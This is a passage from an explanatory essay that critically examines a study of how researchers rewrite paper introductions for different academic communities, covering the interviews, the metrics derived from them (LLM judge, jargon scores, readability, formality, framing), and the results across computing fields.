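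- Physics tutors wanted lab reports to have a section called "Experimental Details". New students tended to write "Materials and Methods", perhaps from school, and the tutors tried to "beat" it out of them.
- Biology tutors had never penalised an essay for being too short.
- Theatre tutors encouraged students to "write dangerously", and one student did so by analysing King Kong as a Wagnerian opera.
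- A history tutor liked essays that announce the steps of their argument, but knew that some colleagues disliked this.

The section heading in physics is a good example of a small norm with real force. Nobody would mention this norm when asked what good writing is, and a student's report that broke it would still be understandable.

General questions can also make fields look more different than they are. In *Culture Shock*, Brammer, Amare and Campbell (2008) interviewed eight members of staff at a private American university, each from a different discipline. Seven valued interpretation, including the biologist and the nursing professor, which contradicts the stereotype that scientists care about rules and people in the humanities care about interpretation. The psychologist and the classicist stressed rules, as did the interviewees in biology, computer science, pharmacy and nursing.

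Only the computer scientist didn't mention interpretation, and his idea of good writing sounded rather mechanical. Later in the interview, he said that people learn to write by revising, which is close to what writing teachers believe. Brammer and colleagues conclude that asking only about the qualities of good writing reinforces stereotypes about disciplines, and that asking how people learned to write brings out what they share. They interviewed one person per discipline, so they can't say what computer scientists in general think, but they give a good reason to be suspicious of any neat contrast that comes from a single question.

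### Rewriting an introduction for another field

Bhatt and colleagues asked what researchers change when they rewrite a paper for a different community. They first ran a short survey to check that researchers do this, advertising it on their own social media accounts and through their organisations. Of the 78 respondents, 66 had adapted a paper for another community, for example after a rejection or because a co-author didn't know the new readers.

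Respondents named NLP 32 times, machine learning 13 times, human–computer interaction (HCI) and digital humanities 11 times each, literary studies four times, and education once. Only 11 respondents named venues instead of fields. Most respondents said they adapt papers at least sometimes, and nearly always change the introduction when they do. The rest of the study therefore covers only introductions.

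Bhatt and colleagues chose ten interviewees from the 39 respondents who had volunteered, prioritizing seniority and a spread of communities. They describe the ten as senior scholars, although one was a doctoral candidate and another a postdoctoral researcher. Six were professors of various ranks, and two worked in industry. All had at least six years of research experience.

Each interviewee brought two or more versions of the introduction to one of their papers, written for different communities. During the 60-minute interview, they shared their screen and explained why they had made each change. The interviewers also asked whether the final version was typical of its new community, and whether the reviews reflected the expectations the author had tried to meet. The last question is especially useful because a reviewer's complaint is evidence from the community itself.

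Two of the researchers then separately coded the first two transcripts, labelling every feature the interviewee mentioned changing. Over three weeks, while they coded further interviews, all three researchers discussed the labels until they agreed on a list. One researcher then used that list to code all ten interviews. The researchers report no measure of agreement between coders, so the numbers below depend on one person's reading.

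The final list has 12 norms in four groups. For four of the norms, the researchers don't say how many people raised them.

| Group | Norm | What varies | Example from the interviews | Raised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Length | How long the paper may be | FAccT allows several more pages than many NLP conferences | 7 |
| Structural | Tables and figures | How authors display their material | Audio researchers easily read a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound | 4 |
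| Stylistic | Jargon | Which terms readers know and accept | At an NLP conference, everyone knows the language model RoBERTa | 4 |
| Stylistic | Readability | How simple the words and sentences are | "Much work" in NLP becomes a "preponderance of work" in education | Not given |
| Stylistic | Formality | The quality and tone of the prose | Informal prose in the humanities allows more ways of presenting an argument | 2 |
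| Stylistic | Verbosity | How many words a point may take | Humanities authors have room to explain why the reader should care | Not given |
| Rhetorical | Quantitative evidence | How much numbers persuade | Clinicians "like seeing numbers everywhere" | 5 |
| Rhetorical | Figurative language | The use of imagery, anecdotes and examples | Some humanities publications expect the introduction to tell a story | 2 |
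| Rhetorical | Framing | Which contribution the author presents as the main one | One community's main result is another's "icing on the cake" | 9 |
| Rhetorical | Narrative organisation | The order of the parts | If the method is the innovation, it comes first | Not given |
| Citational | Canonical works | Which classics an author should cite | Cognitive scientists write of "mental models", HCI researchers of "folk theories" | Not given |
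| Citational | Engagement style | How authors use the works they cite | Humanities authors often quote directly very early | 2 |

Framing is the only norm that nearly every interviewee brought up. To reframe a paper, the author keeps the findings but changes which of them the paper seems to be about. In the invented example of the emigrant letters, the paper is about a dataset and a tagger when written for NLP readers, and about the fading of the home village when written for literary readers. An interviewee who works in both data science and history said that astonishing findings "will get lost" if the introduction frames them wrongly. Another thought that the writing alone could make a paper with the same results much more likely to be accepted.

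A new framing usually brings other changes. An author who decides that the tagger is the main contribution will probably describe it earlier, report its accuracy and perhaps add a diagram. That one decision would affect four of the 12 norms in the table, so the norms aren't independent. A second coder might also have put some remarks under a different heading.

The jargon norm covers more than technical vocabulary. An interviewee who writes for both NLP and education used the word "minorities" in a paper, and the reviewers "got really upset about that word". The interviewee concluded that anyone who hasn't kept up with the trends looks like an outsider. Two other interviewees realised only in hindsight that they should have adapted their jargon more, so the table's figure of four is probably too low as a count of those who had run into the problem.

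Formality turned out to be ambiguous. Two people meant the quality of the prose, but a third meant stating in mathematics what could also be said in words. A machine learning paper full of equations and chatty sentences would be informal in the first sense and formal in the second, so anyone measuring formality has to choose which sense to use.

### What counting and asking each miss

Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees often agree with the earlier studies. One, who works in NLP and literary studies, said that humanities authors have more space and less pressure to be concise. The philosophy articles in Hyland's collection are about twice as long as the engineering ones, and an engineer in his study complained about having to squeeze complex arguments into a word limit. The same literary scholar said that some citations exist to show readers that the author knows the classic work, as the professor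 of German studies also told Russell. Another interviewee disagreed and cites whatever suits the project. Both studies report that the order of sections is more fixed in the sciences.

But the list of 12 norms leaves out hedges, questions, and whether authors call themselves "I", which are among the features that separate Hyland's disciplines most clearly. Perhaps the interviewees had changed "we show" to "we suggest" without noticing. There may also have been little to notice, since seven of the ten listed NLP among their communities, and neighbouring fields in computing may hedge at about the same rate. The interviewers could have tested this with the method of Odell and colleagues, by offering each author a version of the introduction without its hedges and asking whether it was acceptable.

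Hyland's search has the opposite problem, because it only finds differences that show up in particular words. Two introductions can contain the same words and still differ in whether the tagger or the village seems to be the main subject. He acknowledges that readers may also notice when an author declines to draw an obvious conclusion, which a search for his 320 phrases can't detect. His articles are also more than 20 years old, so the exact rates may have changed.

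Hyland's articles are by different people on different subjects, so philosophers may hedge more than engineers because their claims are harder to prove, not because philosophers expect hedging. Comparing two versions of one paper largely avoids this problem, but introductions by ten people are too few to show how common a feature is, while Hyland's 240 articles give a fair idea. A norm that appears in both kinds of evidence, such as the greater length of humanities writing, is better supported than one that appears in only one.

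### Informants who work between fields

Researchers who have moved between fields are good people to ask about how norms differ, because they have seen what happens when they break one. A researcher who has only worked in NLP might never learn that the word "minorities" can annoy a reviewer in another field.

These interviews may exaggerate the differences between communities. Bhatt and colleagues asked interviewees directly how their communities' expectations differ, and people naturally answer that question with contrasts. One interviewee said, "In NLP we care about numbers", and doubted that people in education care about "these quantitative things". Education researchers who analyse test scores would probably disagree. Brammer and colleagues warn about this kind of stereotype, and the words "we" and "they" suggest that the speaker was describing education partly as an outsider.

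Comparing both versions of a paper ensures that the differences are in the texts, but it doesn't prove that the new readers caused them. When a conference rejects a paper, the authors get reviews, think for some months and write a better introduction. They might have made many of the same changes if they had resubmitted it to the first conference. One way to check would be to compare authors who moved in opposite directions. If authors remove numbers when they move from NLP to education and add them when they move from education to NLP, the change probably has to do with the readers.

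Another check would be to show both versions to people who have worked in only one of the fields and ask which they would accept. Bhatt and colleagues concede that interviews with such specialists might have produced a different list of norms. Specialists would be worse at naming what is distinctive about their field, but they would be quick to reject a wrong description of it.

The recruitment method matters less for the survey than for the interviews. A notice about adapting papers, circulated among the researchers' own contacts, will mostly attract people who adapt papers. We therefore can't use the 66 out of 78 to estimate what share of all researchers do it, but they are enough to show that the task is real, which was the survey's purpose. In the interviews, the recruitment method made NLP one side of most comparisons. The list may leave out norms that separate, for example, chemistry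 from law, because none of the ten writes for either. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through social media biased the group towards their own area.

Seven of the ten interviewees mentioned length and five mentioned quantitative evidence, but a difference of two people means very little, especially in loosely structured interviews where some topics may never have come up. A low count also doesn't show that a norm is weak. Only two interviewees mentioned figurative language, but they were the only ones who listed literary studies among their communities.

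## How is a reported norm turned into a number?

One interviewee, who works in NLP and healthcare, passed on what clinical collaborators had said about papers: "they like seeing numbers everywhere". This remark is too vague to score a text by. Before a computer can compare thousands of introductions, someone has to decide, for example, whether a date counts as a number and whether a paper with 30 numbers in one table is better than a paper with one number in every paragraph.

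Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out a framework for doing this. They argue that evaluating generative AI poses the same difficulty that social scientists have long faced in measuring ideology or democracy, and they adapt a scheme that Adcock and Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

- The background concept is everything people might mean by a term.
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition, including which observable things count and how they add up.
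- The instrument is whatever produces the scores, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for human raters.
- The measurements are the scores themselves.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. Researchers might narrow this broad idea to a few groups and a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Raters then count the patterns in a system's output, and the total is the measurement. Because the definition is separate from the instrument, people who know nothing about classifiers can still object to it. For instance, disabled people might point out that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

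### From a remark to a percentage

The background concept behind the clinicians' remark could include sample sizes, significance tests, how evenly the numbers are spread, and how much readers trust numbers over stories. Bhatt and colleagues narrow it to quantitative evidence, which they define as numbers that give "measurable support" to a claim. Percentages, head counts, accuracy scores, prices and hardware specifications count, but citation years, section numbers, equations, dates of historical events and names such as "Llama 2" do not. An introduction's score is the percentage of its sentences that contain such evidence.

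The paper uses an LLM judge, a language model that labels text in place of a human rater. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives the definition, examples that do and don't fit it, and one sentence, then outputs "yes" or "no".

In the NLP version of the invented introduction about emigrant letters, the sentence with the 4,000 letters and the F1 of 0.91 counts, and so does the sentence saying that mentions of the village fall by half, which makes two sentences out of three, or 67%. In the literary version, "March 1851" is only a date, so one sentence out of four counts, or 25%. Both versions report the same halving, so part of the gap comes from how the text is divided into sentences.

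The percentage doesn't capture the whole remark. "Everywhere" suggests that numbers should be spread through the text, but a percentage is the same whether they are spread out or bunched together. The researchers then scored papers from 11 computing communities, none of them clinical. The researchers don't report showing the definition to the interviewees.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity to check before relying on a measurement. The last column applies each to the score for numbers.

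| Validity | What it concerns | Applied to the score for numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition and scores look reasonable | A clinician may find it odd that "The computer has 16GB of RAM" counts as evidence |
| Content | Whether the definition covers the main parts of the concept | The percentage ignores how the numbers are spread |
| Convergent | Whether the scores agree with other measures of the same thing | They should roughly follow a plain count of numerals, without dates and citations |
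| Discriminant | Whether the scores differ from measures of other things | They should not simply follow the amount of mathematics |
| Hypothesis | Whether the scores confirm what people already know | Papers on drug trials should score higher than papers on Kant |
| Predictive | Whether the scores predict something outside the text | Clinical reviewers should ask for more numbers when a paper scores low |
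| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores | Authors might add hardware details just to raise their score |

### When 93% agreement means little

Three people labelled 250 sentences to check the model's judgments, and they agreed with it 93.68% of the time on average. They used the same definition and examples as the model, so their agreement can at most show that the model applies the definition as people do, and even that depends on how many of the sentences contained evidence. It can't show that the definition is good.

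Suppose the raters marked 16 of the 250 sentences. A program that always answered "no" would agree with them on 93.6% of the sentences. So would a judge that found eight of the 16 and wrongly marked eight others. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0 for the program and about 0.47 for the judge. If the raters and the judge had each marked 125 sentences, 93.6% agreement would give a kappa of 0.87.

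Bhatt and colleagues don't say how they chose the 250 sentences. In their results, the judge finds quantitative evidence in fewer than 1% of sentences in human-written introductions, so it would mark about two in a random sample of 250. But 93.68% agreement means about 16 disagreements per rater, and in a random sample most of those would have to be sentences that the rater marked and the judge missed. Perhaps the researchers deliberately picked sentences with more numbers. That would be sensible, but then the agreement figure wouldn't apply to ordinary text. Precision (the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds) would have been more useful.

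Such errors can distort a comparison between communities even when the overall count is about right. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give an example. Suppose 14% of the sentences in party manifestos appeal to some value, and 6% of the sentences in news articles do. A classifier finds half of these sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will report 11.3% for manifestos and 7.7% for news, so a difference of 8 points shrinks to 3.6. In general, if the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups:

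measured difference = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × real difference

In the example this is (0.50 − 0.05) × 8 = 3.6. When Yeste and Rosso tested a classifier on 14,569 sentences labelled by experts, its error rates differed between groups, and a standard correction that assumes equal rates inflated differences up to 3.9-fold. The same could happen with research papers. A judge that recognises accuracy scores in machine learning but misses participant counts in education would make the two fields look more different than they are. The remedy takes fairly little labelling. About 20 hand-labelled documents from each group were enough to improve on raw counts for the clearest differences. For 11 communities, that would mean labelling about 220 introductions.

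### Length, tables and figures

Length is measured in words and in sentences. A program records whether an introduction mentions tables or figures by searching for words such as "table", "fig." and "figures". Bhatt and colleagues checked ten introductions from each community by hand, 110 in total, and found no mistakes, so the error rate is probably below 3%.

It would be higher in literary studies, where people write about figures of speech and historical figures. The search also doesn't distinguish one figure from six, or a photograph from the spectrograms that audio researchers read easily.

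### Counting jargon

A community's jargon should consist of words that it uses more than other communities do. Zhang, Hamilton and colleagues (2017), in *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape*, used this idea to compare 283 discussion groups on the website Reddit. "Risotto", for example, comes up in the cooking group and seldom anywhere else. Bhatt and colleagues measure the association between a word w and a community c with a variant called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

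NPMI(w, c) = log[p(w,c) / (p(w) p(c))] / −log p(w,c)

Here p(w) is the word's share of all the text, p(c) is the community's share, and p(w,c) is the share made up of that word in that community's papers. If the word were equally common inside and outside the community, p(w,c) would equal p(w) times p(c), and the score would be 0. The score is 1 for a perfect association and −1 for a word the community never uses.

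If a collection has a million words, a tenth of them from NLP papers, and the word "corpus" occurs 200 times, we would expect 20 of those occurrences to be in NLP papers by chance. If 150 are, the word is 7.5 times as common there as expected. The natural logarithm of 7.5 is 2.01. Those 150 occurrences are 0.00015 of all the words in the collection, and −log 0.00015 is 8.80. Dividing 2.01 by 8.80 gives an NPMI of about 0.23.

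Dividing by −log p(w,c) keeps rare words from dominating the ranking. Suppose another word occurs only ten times, nine of them in NLP. It is nine times as common there as expected, so without the division it would score 2.20 and rank above "corpus", which would score 2.01. The division lowers its score to 0.19 and puts it second. Instead of dividing, Zhang and colleagues kept only the most frequent 5% of words. Bhatt and colleagues ignore words with fewer than three uses, and apparently also words that occur in only one community, although those might be the purest jargon.

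The specificity score of an introduction is the average NPMI of its words for a given community. This average reflects topic as well as vocabulary. A paper about classrooms will repeat "student" and "teacher", so it will score high for education even if anyone could understand it. Zhang and colleagues accepted this because what people in an online group talk about is part of the group's identity. It is a bigger problem for writing norms, because the reviewers who objected to "minorities" wanted a different word for the same people, not a different topic. The score should be easier to interpret when someone rewrites an introduction for another field, since the topic then stays much the same.

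A word count also misses words that change meaning between fields. "Bias" is a kind of voltage in optoelectronics, a preference in cognitive psychology and an error in climatology. In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tried to separate such senses in 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. They used a language model to suggest five replacements for each occurrence of a common word. A program then grouped the replacements that tended to come up together and treated each group as a sense. For "bias", the replacements "charge" and "preference" would end up in different groups. The researchers could then calculate NPMI for senses as well as words. In pure mathematics, "power" scores −0.02 as a word, which makes it look like ordinary English, but 0.19 in its mathematical sense.

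Lucy and colleagues tested the method against Wiktionary, an online dictionary that labels some definitions by field. At the same cut-off, sense scores picked up more of the labelled words than word scores did. In most fields except medicine and physics, abstracts contained less jargon in general journals such as *Nature* than in specialised ones. This is good evidence that the measure works, because one would expect researchers to use less jargon when they write for outsiders. Abstracts with more jargon also tended to attract citations from a narrower range of fields, but this doesn't establish that the jargon was the cause.

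Separating word senses revealed the most additional jargon in subfields of mathematics, technology, physics and economics. A plain word count therefore probably understates the jargon of computing communities, which Bhatt and colleagues compare. Phrases remain a problem for both methods. For example, Lucy and colleagues can capture the chemists' phrase "title compound" only through an unusual sense of "title".

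### Readability and formality

For readability, Bhatt and colleagues use the reading-ease score that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948. *Applying Text Mining to Analyze Human Question Asking in Creativity Research* (2025) gives the formula as:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text. A sentence of 25 words and 45 syllables has 1.8 syllables per word, so it scores 206.835 − 25.4 − 152.3, or about 29, which counts as difficult to read. An introduction's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

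The formula reflects the contrast one interviewee drew between NLP and education. If the 25-word sentence contains "much work", changing that to "a preponderance of work" brings the sentence to 27 words and 50 syllables and lowers its score to about 23. But "We fix the rank of the sheaf" and "We fix the leg of the chair" both score 115, although only mathematicians can follow the first.

*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports two objections to using such scores on research papers. The first is that long words and sentences are appropriate in science, so a low score needn't be a fault. This doesn't matter here, because the aim is to find out what a community expects, and some communities may expect difficult prose. The second, more serious objection is that sentence length and syllable counts can't capture how easy a text is to read. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared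 reading ease with human judgments across five datasets and found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.58 in size, where 1 would mean that both put the texts in the same order. Flesch's formula therefore measures readability only moderately well, though it is a good measure of long words and long sentences. Metrics based on language models did better, reaching 0.73 at best.

The formality metric has a worse problem because it scores introductions with a language model that learned formality from Yahoo Answers, a website where people ask strangers questions. The model, DeBERTa, scores each sentence, and the introduction gets the average. Its training data is the GYAFC dataset, which Rao and Tetreault (2018) describe in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*. They took informal sentences of five to 25 words from the site and paid workers to rewrite them formally. They chose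 sentences about entertainment and relationships because those topics had the most informal writing. For example, "Gotta see both sides of the story" became "You have to consider both sides of the story."

A model can learn from such pairs to tell chat from tidy prose, but nearly all research papers are tidy prose. On a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), the rewrites averaged 0.12, about neutral. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) had a language model recheck 1,000 of the "formal" sentences against a stricter definition, which looks for features such as hedging and the passive voice, and only 98 passed. That definition is also disputable, since plenty of formal papers use the active "we show". Still, the pairs clearly include few examples that would teach a model the difference between a formal paper and a slightly less formal one.

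Bhatt and colleagues concede that their metric may not detect such differences. It also doesn't match either of the two senses in which the interviewees used the word. The researchers went from a broad idea to a ready-made classifier without first defining the idea, which looks like the jump that Wallach and colleagues warn about.

### Order and framing

To measure narrative order, a classifier labels each sentence as background, objective, method or result. Each sentence also gets a position between 0, the start of the introduction, and 1, the end. For each label, Bhatt and colleagues then calculate the skew of the positions:

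skew = average of (position − mean position)³ / (standard deviation)³

Suppose method sentences occur at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Most are early and one is much later, so the skew is positive, at about 1. If most were late and one were much earlier, the skew would be negative.

The researchers use skew to capture where each kind of sentence tends to appear, but skew measures how lopsided the positions are. Sentences reporting results at positions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a skew of 0, and so do those at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In a large collection, sentences that cluster near the start will usually have a long tail towards the end, and therefore a positive skew, so skew probably works as a rough measure of position. The average position would have been simpler and safer.

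The labels come from a classifier developed for *Scim* (2022), a tool that highlights key sentences for people skimming a paper. Its developers first trained the classifier on abstracts, but it did poorly on the rest of a paper. They then trained it further on sentences from 3,051 NLP papers, using rough rules to label the sentences automatically. One rule treated words like "novel" and "propose" as signs of novelty.

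On 20 NLP papers, the classifier identified important sentences with an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.533, compared with 0.725 for human annotators against one another. This test doesn't show how well the classifier tells a method from a result, or how well it works outside NLP. Bhatt and colleagues may also have used a different version from the one the developers tested, because their labels include background where those in *Scim* include novelty.

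Framing was the norm that nearly every interviewee raised, and it may be the hardest to count. The researchers approach it through the values that a paper appeals to. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) had already identified ten values by reading 100 abstracts for sentences that express why something is desirable. Two of them then labelled 1,032 sentences from abstracts in 86 computing venues. Authors seldom name a value outright and more often imply it with a stock phrase, such as "create a dataset" for novelty or "adapts to unseen tasks" for generalizability.

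Lists of such words and phrases detected the values with F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88, and did better than prompted language models on at least five of the ten values. Jiang and colleagues ran the lists on 226,600 abstracts and found that papers on operating systems emphasise efficiency and performance, while computer vision papers emphasise performance, generalizability and novelty. Papers in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as HCI, were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty.

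Bhatt and colleagues built their own word lists from the same labelled sentences. The table gives the precision of each list on test sentences they had set aside.

| Value | What counts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equity, privacy and ethics | 0.96 |
| Generalizability | Working across many tasks or conditions | 0.87 |
| Performance | Success rate, often compared with earlier methods | 0.83 |
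| Efficiency | Saving time, money, data or computing power | 0.79 |
| Novelty | Introducing something new or filling a gap | 0.77 |
| Simplicity | Avoiding complexity | 0.71 |
| Usability | Being easy to use, interpretable or accessible | 0.68 |
| Openness | Sharing data and methods, collaboration, future work | 0.67 |
| Understanding | Explaining a phenomenon or building theory | 0.67 |
| Society | Effects on communities and social change | 0.33 |

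The word lists have an average precision of 73%, but the society list has a precision of only 33%, so two out of three sentences it picks out are wrong. Its precision was 65% on the sentences the researchers used to build it, so the chosen words suited those sentences better than new ones. The 33% is a rough figure because the test set has only about 300 sentences, and probably few of them concern society. The researchers don't report recall, so we don't know how many sentences the lists miss.

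Each introduction then becomes a list of ten percentages, one for each value. To compare two introductions, a and b, the researchers use cosine similarity:

similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 when both introductions mention the values in the same proportions. Suppose one introduction appeals to performance in 40% of its sentences and to novelty in 20%, and another does the same but also mentions effects on society in 10%, or three sentences out of 30. Their similarity is 0.98. Adding three sentences on how a system could harm a community would hardly change the score, even though the author might well call that a new framing. If an introduction contains none of the listed words, as could easily happen with the literary version of the emigrant letters, all ten percentages are 0 and the formula gives no result.

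Jiang and colleagues' dataset covers abstracts, and they advise against using it to draw conclusions about other sections of a paper. The researchers use it for introductions anyway, even though August and Antoniak worked on both studies. The advice seems right, because authors spend more of an introduction than of an abstract describing other people's work, and a sentence that calls an earlier method efficient could count as an appeal to efficiency even if the paper is about something else.

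### Norms without a metric

Bhatt and colleagues measure eight of their 12 norms. They leave out verbosity and figurative language because they found no reliable metrics, and the two citation norms because they couldn't reliably match citations in the text to the cited papers. Leaving a norm out is better than measuring it badly, but these omissions favour computing over the humanities. The interviewees' examples of verbosity, storytelling and early quotation all came from the humanities, while computing researchers talk about several of the remaining norms, such as numerical evidence and tables. The literary version of the emigrant letters opens with a woman and a well, which is what readers would notice first. The classifier would probably label those sentences as background, and none of the other metrics would detect the choice. Two communities could therefore have nearly identical scores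 and still expect quite different introductions.

The researchers could have kept some of what they dropped. Finding out whether authors cite a field's classics requires matching citations to papers, but counting citations per 1,000 words, as Hyland did, does not. Counting quotation marks near citations would give a rough idea of how early in a paper authors quote. Figurative language is harder to measure, but an LLM judge could have attempted it using a definition from the two interviewees who raised the subject. People would also have needed to label enough anecdotes and metaphors to show how many the judge misses.

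## Do the numbers match what researchers say about their fields?

Bhatt and colleagues applied their metrics to the introductions of 81,178 papers from 38 publication venues, which they sorted by hand into 11 computer science communities. For example, ACL and five other conferences represent NLP, and AAAI and IJCAI represent AI.

They also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average by bootstrapping. A program draws papers at random from one community, putting each back before drawing the next, until it has drawn as many as the community contains. It averages their scores, then repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of those averages. It shows how much an average depends on which papers were in the collection, but it doesn't account for errors in the metric or for the choice of venues. The figures for economics and computation, for instance, come from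 just two conferences.

The table gives the averages. In the last two columns, higher scores mean a more distinctive vocabulary and easier text.

| Community | Words | Mention a figure | Mention a table | Specificity | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and computation | 1,107 | 10% | 5% | 0.029 | 33 |
| Machine learning | 695 | 30% | 7% | 0.011 | 29 |
| Data mining | 691 | 39% | 7% | 0.008 | 27 |
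| AI | 663 | 33% | 7% | 0.005 | 31 |
| Computer vision | 655 | 69% | 6% | 0.020 | 26 |
| Web and recommendation systems | 616 | 25% | 6% | 0.012 | 27 |
| Information retrieval | 610 | 33% | 8% | 0.011 | 26 |
| HCI | 605 | 32% | 4% | 0.032 | 24 |
| NLP | 531 | 32% | 12% | 0.014 | 33 |
| Speech | 528 | 10% | 3% | 0.027 | 27 |
| Education | 423 | 6% | 3% | 0.045 | 25 |

Some of these results are unsurprising. Computer vision researchers study images, and 69% of their introductions mention a figure. Introductions in economics and computation are 2.6 times as long as those in education. This fits the interviewees' claim that length varies, although page limits could explain much of the gap.

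### Style, framing and order

Education introductions are harder to read than NLP ones, with a reading-ease score of 25 against 33. Sentences in both communities average between 22 and 23 words, so almost all of the gap must come from longer words, which add about nine syllables per 100 words. One interviewee associated the word "preponderance" with education journals. But the subject may explain some of the difference, since "university" and "assessment" are long words too.

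Every community scores above 0 for specificity, which Bhatt and colleagues take as confirmation of what the interviewees said about jargon. However, the metric nearly guarantees this result. The researchers seem to have calculated the associations from the same papers they then scored, and a community's papers contain many of the words that are more common there. If someone shuffled all the papers into 11 random piles, each pile would probably score slightly above 0 for its own words. Those scores would be a better baseline than 0.

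Education has the most distinctive vocabulary, partly because the field is a small part of the collection. The reported averages imply that education accounts for about 1.4% of the papers and 1% of the words, and NLP for about 23% and 19%. A word that occurs almost only in education papers is therefore about 100 times as common in them as in the whole collection, while a word that occurs almost only in NLP papers can be at most about five times as common. Normalising the scores doesn't remove this disadvantage for large fields. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because HCI and information retrieval each supply about 5 or 6% of the papers, and HCI scores nearly three times as high.

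Formality hardly varies, with averages from 0.053 in HCI to 0.057 in AI. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that computing communities may be similarly formal, or that the classifier may miss the differences. The results can't show which explanation is right. A few hundred introductions from history or literary studies would help, because the interviewees' remarks about prose quality mostly concerned the humanities.

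The numbers for framing are more puzzling. Nine of the ten interviewees said they reframe papers for new readers, yet the values AI papers appeal to have a similarity of 0.99, out of a possible 1, to those in the papers of all other communities. The similarity is 0.97 for NLP papers and 0.88 for machine learning papers. Computing communities may share most of their values, but the metric relies on a word list and could easily miss an author's decision to present a dataset as the main contribution instead of a by-product. The interviews are better evidence on this point, because the nine interviewees were experienced authors who had their own revisions in front of them.

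The order of an introduction varies more. Background comes first in all 11 communities, which fits one interviewee's description of computing papers as formulaic. However, the collection has no humanities papers to compare them with. Statements of a paper's aims tend to come earlier in AI, machine learning, NLP, and economics and computation. In the other seven communities, they become steadily more common towards the end of the introduction.

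Results come early in AI papers, and Bhatt and colleagues connect this with interviewees' remarks that AI, machine learning and NLP value methods that perform well. Their skew scores support this for AI and machine learning but not for NLP. Results have a skew of −0.35 in NLP and −0.23 in the other communities combined, and a lower score roughly means that results come later in the paper.

### Do education researchers care about numbers?

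The interviewee who writes for both NLP and education doubted that people in education care about "these quantitative things". But a high percentage of sentences in the education papers contain quantitative evidence, which Bhatt and colleagues call somewhat surprising.

The two findings concern different groups of people. The education papers come from four venues close to computing: EDM (educational data mining), SIGCSE (computer science education), AIED (artificial intelligence in education) and L@S (learning at scale). Someone who has analysed the mouse clicks of 40,000 students on an online course will probably report that number. The interviewee was talking about education journals, and the collection contains none, so it neither refutes nor supports the interviewee's claim. To test it, the researchers would need introductions from journals on classrooms, teachers and school policy.

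The data better support the same interviewee's remark that NLP researchers "care about numbers". Quantitative evidence appears in 0.73% of sentences in NLP introductions and 0.56% elsewhere. The difference is about one sentence in 590, or one sentence in every 25 NLP introductions, so even a small error rate in the LLM judge could produce it.

Another interviewee said that computer vision and machine learning value "technical contributions and numerical evidence", but both communities score below the average of the others. In machine learning, the share is 0.47%, against 0.63% elsewhere. The interviewee may still be right, because authors can value numbers and keep them for the results section.

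### Low variance and strong norms

Bhatt and colleagues also report that scores for quantitative evidence vary least in machine learning, NLP and AI. They suggest that the amount of such evidence is a strong norm in these fields, because members of a community that agrees on how to do something should do it in similar ways.

A table in the same paper gives the standard deviation, which measures how much individual papers differ from their community's average. AI and machine learning do have the lowest values, but NLP is only sixth lowest of the 11, behind computer vision, speech and information retrieval. The most likely explanation is that "variance" in the text refers to the width of the bootstrap intervals. That width depends on the number of papers, n, as well as on how much they differ:

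margin of error ≈ 1.96 × standard deviation / √n

The next table applies this formula to five communities. The paper counts are estimates from the reported averages, and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Community | Papers (estimate) | Standard deviation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 15,000 | 0.69 | ±0.01 |
| Machine learning | 17,000 | 0.75 | ±0.01 |
| NLP | 18,000 | 1.01 | ±0.01 |
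| Computer vision | 4,000 | 0.79 | ±0.02 |
| Education | 1,100 | 1.36 | ±0.08 |

NLP papers differ from one another more than computer vision papers do, but NLP has the narrower interval because it has over four times as many papers. The three communities with the supposedly strong norm are the three largest. Collecting another 17,000 education papers would shrink the interval for education to about a quarter of its width, even if education researchers didn't change how they write.

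The standard deviation is a better measure of agreement, but it has problems here too. Scores this close to 0 can't vary much, and most introductions probably contain no quantitative evidence. If the low spread in machine learning does reflect a norm, it could just as well be a norm of leaving numbers out of the introduction. The spread also depends on the length of the introductions. One numerical sentence adds about 5 points to the score of a typical education introduction (19 sentences), but only 3 to that of a typical machine learning introduction (33 sentences), so authors in the two fields could have the same habits and still produce different spreads.

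### What common practice can show

Even a reliable count covers only what authors did in papers that reviewers accepted. About 31% of the computer vision introductions don't mention a figure, so mentioning one is common but can't be a strict requirement. To find out what reviewers insist on, researchers would have to look at rejected papers and the reasons for rejecting them. They could do this for at least one venue in the collection, the machine learning conference ICLR, which publishes its reviews of rejected papers.

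Researchers may also follow a practice they don't endorse. They might list their contributions because they think reviewers want a list, while the reviewers, who are authors themselves, would be happy without one. The published papers would look the same whether or not researchers endorsed the practice.

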